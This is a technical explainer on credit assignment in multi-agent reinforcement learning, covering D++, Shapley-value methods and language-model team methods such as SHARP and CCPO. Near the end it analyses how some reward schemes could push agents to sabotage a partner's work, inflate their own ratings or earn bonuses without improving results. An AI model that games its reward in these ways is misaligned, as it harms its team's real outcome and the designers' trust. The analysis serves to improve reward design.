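Having more agents than a task needs can make it more likely that one agent's choice affects the reward. Suppose 12 rovers each pick one of ten sites at random, and a site yields a fixed reward if at least $m$ rovers are there. A rover's choice changes the total reward only if exactly $m-1$ of the other 11 have picked its site. This happens 21% of the time for $m = 3$, but only 0.25% of the time for $m = 6$. It would happen less often with real rovers, because they also have to find the sites and arrive at the same time.

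The rarity can reinforce itself. If each agent could earn 0.2 by working alone, agent 1 would do better on the joint task only when $p$ is above 0.2. Two agents that both start at $p = 0.1$ will learn to avoid the joint task, and each agent's avoidance makes the task even less attractive to the other.

### D++: what would extra copies add?

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, tackled this problem by turning the WLU's question around. Instead of removing the agent, D++ compares the world as it is with a world that contains extra copies of the agent. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer, in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, write the reward for agent $i$ with $n$ extra copies as

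$$D^{++}_i(n) = \frac{G(z \text{ plus } n \text{ copies of } i) - G(z)}{n}.$$

If a task needs $m$ agents, the designer works out each agent's payoff like this:

1. Calculate the agent's WLU.
2. Calculate $D^{++}$ with $m-1$ copies, which would let the agent and its copies finish the task by themselves.
3. If this is no higher than the WLU, pay the WLU.
4. Otherwise, try one copy, then two, and so on, and pay the first value that is higher than the one before.

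For example, suppose a site is worth 12 and needs three rovers:

| Rovers at the site | $G$ | WLU of each | $D^{++}$, one copy | $D^{++}$, two copies | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lone rover now earns 6 for reaching the site, and a second rover earns 12 for joining the first. The payoff therefore rewards rovers for gathering at the site even before $G$ rises. A fourth rover still earns nothing, as it should.

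Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ on simulated rovers that had to observe points of interest together. Each rover was controlled by a neural network drawn from its own population. Training mutated the networks, formed teams by drawing one from each population, and kept those with the highest payoffs. In one set of runs, 12 identical rovers had to observe ten points, each of which needed three observers or, in a harder version, six. In another, nine rovers of three types had to observe 15 points, each of which needed either one rover of each type or three of one type and one of each of the others.

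D++ did better than both the team payoff and the WLU, which had more trouble when the points needed more rovers or a mixture of types. For the mixed teams, Rahmattalabi and colleagues plotted performance against the number of times they evaluated $G$, which is a fair comparison because D++ needs extra evaluations.

The good results with mixed teams are a little surprising, because copies of one rover can't supply the other types. Dixit and colleagues found that rovers in mixed teams failed to coordinate if they could imagine only copies of themselves. In their design, each rover learns which types of partner to imagine by tracking which ones have produced a reward before. In a test with ten rovers and 18 points that each needed three observers, this did over 40% better than choosing types at random. It still worked well with 15 types, while random choice got much worse.

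### D++ is not factored

When a lone rover reaches the site in the example, its payoff rises from 0 to 6 while $G$ stays at 0. D++ is designed to reward the rover in this way, but the reward can also keep agents at a bad equilibrium.

Suppose a team has only two rovers. Site A is worth 12 and needs three rovers, while sites B and C are worth 10 each and need only one. If both rovers go to A, each receives 12 under D++, so neither gains by leaving for a payoff of 10. Both stay at A even though the team has no third rover, and $G$ remains 0 when it could be 20. Under the WLU, each would receive nothing at A, so they would leave.

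In this example, the designer could fix the problem by never adding more copies than there are real agents that could still arrive. But a rover might still wait for partners that are more useful elsewhere. Another option is to use D++ early in training and switch to the WLU once the agents have learned to cooperate. D++ also requires a formula for $G$ that covers agents that aren't there, which is hard to provide outside a simulator.

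A curriculum changes the training task rather than the payoff. In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer gradually change the number of agents a task needs and the size of the area, and find that this helps agents cope with rare rewards. The payoffs can remain factored for the version of the task the agents are currently learning. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) proposes exploration rewards for tasks that give no reward until a minimum number of agents cooperate.

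### Averaging over groups

The Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could arrive, gives each agent 1/2 in both versions of the two-agent task. So the payoffs add up to 1, the total value the agents produce.

But the agents now have the wrong incentives. Each leaves for an outside job if $x$ is above 1/2. A duplicate therefore stays when it could add 0.4 elsewhere, and a necessary partner leaves for a job worth 0.6, which lowers the group's total by 0.4. The Shapley value also gives no reward to the first agent to arrive at a joint task, because it averages only over smaller groups of the agents who are present. An agent alone at a task for two still gets 0.

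Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose using the full Shapley value to assign credit in teams of language models. To value a smaller group of agents, they replay the recorded conversation up to the first turn of a missing agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, while the missing ones stay silent or are replaced by a fixed model. A judge then divides each agent's credit among its messages. When the team fails, the method looks for the first error instead. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments.

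Re-running the conversation lets the other agents react to the absence, but ten agents form 1,024 possible groups to evaluate.

Under the Shapley value, an agent can earn credit by copying another agent's work, although Yang and colleagues argue that a duplicate gets almost none. In the two-agent example, the duplicate gets 1/2 and the original agent's credit falls from 1 to 1/2. Yang and colleagues also say that the credits add up to the team's score, which is true only if a team made up entirely of stand-ins scores zero. If the stand-ins could solve the task 30% of the time, the agents' credits would on average add up to 0.3 less than the team's score.

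### Credit at several group sizes

Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent may work in groups of several sizes at once. In their example, one robot helps two others carry a fridge while also carrying a backpack on its own. Their method, MACA, starts from a critic's estimate $Q$, as COMA does, but subtracts a weighted mixture of three averages of $Q$:

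- over the agent's own possible actions, as COMA does
- over the actions of the whole team, as MAPPO does
- over the actions of the agent and those closely connected to it, which the critic picks out from what the agents observe

Suppose two agents can each complete a task alone, each works half the time, and the global payoff is 1 if the task is completed and 0 otherwise. An agent's credit is the actual payoff minus an average payoff. If both agents work, the actual payoff is 1. Averaging over only one agent's own action also gives 1, because the other agent still completes the task, so the first agent's credit is 0. Averaging over both agents' actions gives 3/4, so each agent's credit is 1/4.

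However, this doesn't change what the agents learn on average. With either baseline, an agent gets 1/2 more for working than for resting, averaged over the other agent's actions. In all three averages, the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so by the policy-gradient identity they affect only the noise in the gradient estimate, if the critic is accurate.

Zhao and Xie tested MACA on battles in StarCraft with five random seeds each. These are some of the average percentages of battles won:

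| Battle | MACA | MAPPO | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 marines on each side | 99.3 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.0 | 75.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 protoss on each side | 75.8 | 53.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 terran on each side | 75.0 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 zerg on each side | 62.9 | 39.8 | 1.0 |

In the protoss battle, dropping the average over connected agents lowered MACA's win rate from 75.8% to 52.5%. Dropping the whole-team average lowered it to 65.0%, and dropping the single-agent average lowered it to 61.9%. MACA's more elaborate critic explains little of its lead, since using the same critic with only the whole-team average gave a win rate of 55.8%.

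These results show that the mixture trains better in this setting, but not that it assigns credit more accurately. COMA's choice of baseline doesn't easily explain its near-total failure, because that baseline should give the same average update as the others. COMA also did far better in the smaller battles that Foerster and colleagues used. The failure seems more likely to come from errors in the critic or from the way the training method uses the signal.

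### SHARP: masking a worker's messages

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for training teams of language models to answer questions with search and other tools. A planner splits each question into subtasks, workers carry them out, and the planner writes the answer. The planner and workers are all the same model, given different instructions.

SHARP's name refers to the Shapley value, but it doesn't average over groups. Let $R$ be 1 if the team's answer is right and 0 otherwise. To calculate worker $m$'s credit, SHARP masks that worker's messages, gets a new answer from the planner, and takes $R - R_{-m}$, where $R_{-m}$ is the new answer's score. This single removal is the WLU with the worker clamped to "absent". If two workers both found the right answer, each gets 0, whereas the Shapley value would divide some credit between them.

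In one worked example, a team has to answer what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. The team gives the correct answer, 92%, with the help of a search worker. When the worker's reply is masked, the planner guesses 85%, so the worker's credit is 1.

Each worker's full reward is

$$0.9R + 0.9(R - R_{-m}) + 0.1T = 1.8\big(R - \tfrac12 R_{-m}\big) + 0.1T,$$

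where $T$ is the fraction of the worker's tool calls that were valid. If the worker can't influence $R_{-m}$, everything except the tool term is a difference utility with half of the usual subtraction. The tool term isn't factored, but it is small. A worker would accept at most a 5.6-point drop in the team's chance of success to get the full tool reward.

A worker can often influence $R_{-m}$, though, because masking leaves the other workers' messages in place. Suppose worker 1 identifies an author and worker 2 then looks up where that author was born. If we mask worker 1, the birthplace remains in worker 2's message, so the answer is still right and worker 1 gets no credit. Worker 2's message belongs to worker 1's effect set, so the designer should clamp it too. The team reward $0.9R$ is a useful safeguard because it still rewards worker 1 for the right answer.

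All results below use the same 8-billion-parameter model. MATPO, an earlier method, trains a planner and workers on the team's reward without assigning credit to individual agents.

| Design | MuSiQue (% correct) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, no training | 38.23 | 26.34 |
| Single agent, trained | 45.93 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 32.56 |

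The main reported gain over other multi-agent systems is 14.05%, but that average includes an untrained team. Compared with MATPO, the average score rose by 1.75 points, or about 6%. The largest gain was 3.76 points on MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. Its test set has only 200 questions, so that gain amounts to seven or eight questions. Giving credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.60, and giving credit only to the workers raised it to 48.00.

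Calculating every worker's credit also nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. But the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100.

After training, 13.0% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. Removing any one of the remaining 83% or so would not have changed whether the answer was right or wrong. Removing a single worker doesn't show whether it was spare or did its part of a joint task that failed.

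### CCPO: answering without the Thinker

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a pair of agents that answer maths problems. A Thinker writes reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the answer. In the paper's method, CCPO, the Solver also answers without the Thinker. The Thinker's credit is the joint score minus the Solver's solo score.

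Subtracting the Solver's solo score gives a cleaner counterfactual than masking, because the Solver writes its solo answer without seeing anything from the Thinker. The Thinker therefore can't affect the subtracted score, and the policy-gradient identity applies. Li and colleagues prove that the subtraction also reduces noise if the solo score is closer to the best possible baseline than zero is.

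The Solver can't have a matching credit, because without the Solver there is no answer. CCPO instead gives it a weighted mixture of the joint score and the solo score, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has been helpful in the past. This mixture isn't a difference utility. The solo score only adds noise to the reward for the answer that the Solver wrote with the Thinker's help. If CCPO also uses the mixture to train the solo answers, the Solver partly learns to do without the Thinker, which is not the team's objective.

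With GRPO as the training method, CCPO beat the team payoff in 13 of 18 comparisons across four models and five sets of problems. On MATH500, the set most like the training problems, CCPO scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with all four models. With another optimiser, GSPO, it won seven comparisons, tied three and lost five. These results are fairly weak evidence that individual credit works better, because each comes from a single run and CCPO used more computation than the team payoff.

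There may have been little credit to assign. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three of the trained teams, accuracy on MATH500 fell by only 1.4 to 4.6 points. The Solver could handle most problems alone, so the Thinker's credit on those problems is zero.

Li and colleagues also tried a method with no counterfactual, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. The ratings move each agent's reward up or down by at most 0.2. With GSPO, the method beat the team payoff in six comparisons, tied in six and lost in three. It is much harder to justify in theory, since an agent can change its own reward by changing its rating without changing the answer.

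### Choosing which messages to keep

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses credit without training any model. Three GPT-5 agents act as medical specialists and discuss a patient with a rare disease for up to three rounds. The system scores each message, turns the best quarter into short written lessons, and shows relevant lessons to the specialists in later cases. All the lessons come from 30 cases.

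They compare three ways of dividing the team's score among the specialists. The "naive" method, despite its name, doesn't divide it equally. It divides it in proportion to a language-model judge's ratings of the messages. The difference method estimates how much worse the round would have gone without a specialist's message, either by re-running it with an empty message or by using a learned estimate. The Shapley method averages such differences over a sample of orders. The table shows how often the correct disease appeared among the team's top suggestions:

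| Credit | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's ratings | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| Difference | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

The difference method and the judge's ratings performed too similarly to tell which was better. The Shapley method did worse at ranking the correct disease first. Hu and colleagues found that it tended to favour messages that helped the specialists agree, whereas the most useful lessons came from decisive steps in the diagnosis. That explanation is plausible, but each collection of lessons came from so few cases that chance could also have contributed.

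Incentives don't matter in this system, because the credits are used only to select text and no agent learns to earn them. All that matters is which messages deserved credit. Yet the Shapley value, which is designed for sharing out credit, had no advantage.

### What rescaling and clipping do

All of these systems adjust the raw credits before using them. Multiplying an agent's payoff by a positive number that the agent can't influence keeps the payoff factored, but several of the adjustments do more than that.

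Hu and colleagues convert the specialists' credits $q_i$ into shares proportional to $e^{\beta q_i}$. Two duplicates that each have a credit of 0 then get half each, and so do two necessary partners that each have a credit of 1. The shares therefore don't distinguish duplicates from necessary partners, although this distinction is what made the WLU a good incentive.

Training agents on such shares could even encourage sabotage. Suppose $\beta = 10$, agent 1 contributes 0.4 and agent 2 contributes 0.6, for a total of 1. Agent 1's share is 12%, so it earns 0.12. If agent 1 ruined agent 2's work, the total would fall to 0.4, but agent 1's share would rise to 98% and it would earn 0.39.

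SHARP gives the planner a bonus proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits clipped to zero. Suppose a worker turns a wrong answer into a right one 10% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one equally often. Calling this worker doesn't change the team's accuracy, but the average clipped credit is 0.1, so the planner earns a bonus for calling it.

Removing the clipping wouldn't fully align the planner, because the planner can also influence the score that is subtracted. Suppose it could either answer a question from memory and be right 90% of the time, or rely on a worker and be right 80% of the time, but always be wrong if that worker were removed. Answering from memory earns no bonus. If the planner's bonus has the same weight per unit of credit as the workers' bonus, the planner earns 0.81 by answering from memory and 1.44 by relying on the worker.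 In practice, SHARP's training slightly reduced the share of harmful calls, so these incentives didn't dominate.

**Squashing large values.** CCPO standardises the Thinker's credit and then applies the function tanh, which flattens large values. This is harmless when answers are either right or wrong, because for any solo score a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one. With graded scores, it can favour an approach with a lower average score. Suppose the solo score is 0, the running average is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A safe approach that always scores 0.5 gets a reward of $\tanh(2) = 0.96$. A risky approach that scores 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise 0, has a higher average score, but its average reward is only $0.6 \times \tanh(4) = 0.60$.

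GRPO takes the reward for each attempt at a question, subtracts the average over several attempts at the same question, and divides by their standard deviation. If seven of eight attempts have a credit of 0 and one has a credit of 1, the 1 becomes about 2.6. If four of the eight have a credit of 1, each of those stays at 1. Individual credits are often zero, so rare non-zero values can produce very large updates. This may partly explain why Ben-Gal and Tong found that marginal contributions became noisier than the team payoff under GRPO.

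Dividing by the spread doesn't change which behaviour earns more on average within one question, but it changes how much each question counts. If the team answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and with many attempts the updates raise the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the questions instead of the sum of $p$. Suppose a change in behaviour raises the success rate on one question from 50% to 60% and lowers it on another from 99% to 92%. The sum of the success rates rises by 3 percentage points, but the rescaled objective falls by 0.17. This also happens with the team payoff.

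Giving each agent its own scale causes a further problem if the agents share a model, as they do in SHARP. Suppose a small change to the model's weights would raise the team's score by 1 unit through the planner's behaviour and lower it by 2 units through a worker's, for a net loss of 1. If the planner's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the worker's have a standard deviation of 1, dividing each effect by that agent's standard deviation gives +5 and −2, so training makes the change anyway. Using the same scale for every role would prevent this. So would using separate models for the planner and the worker, because each scale would then affect only the size of that agent's own updates.
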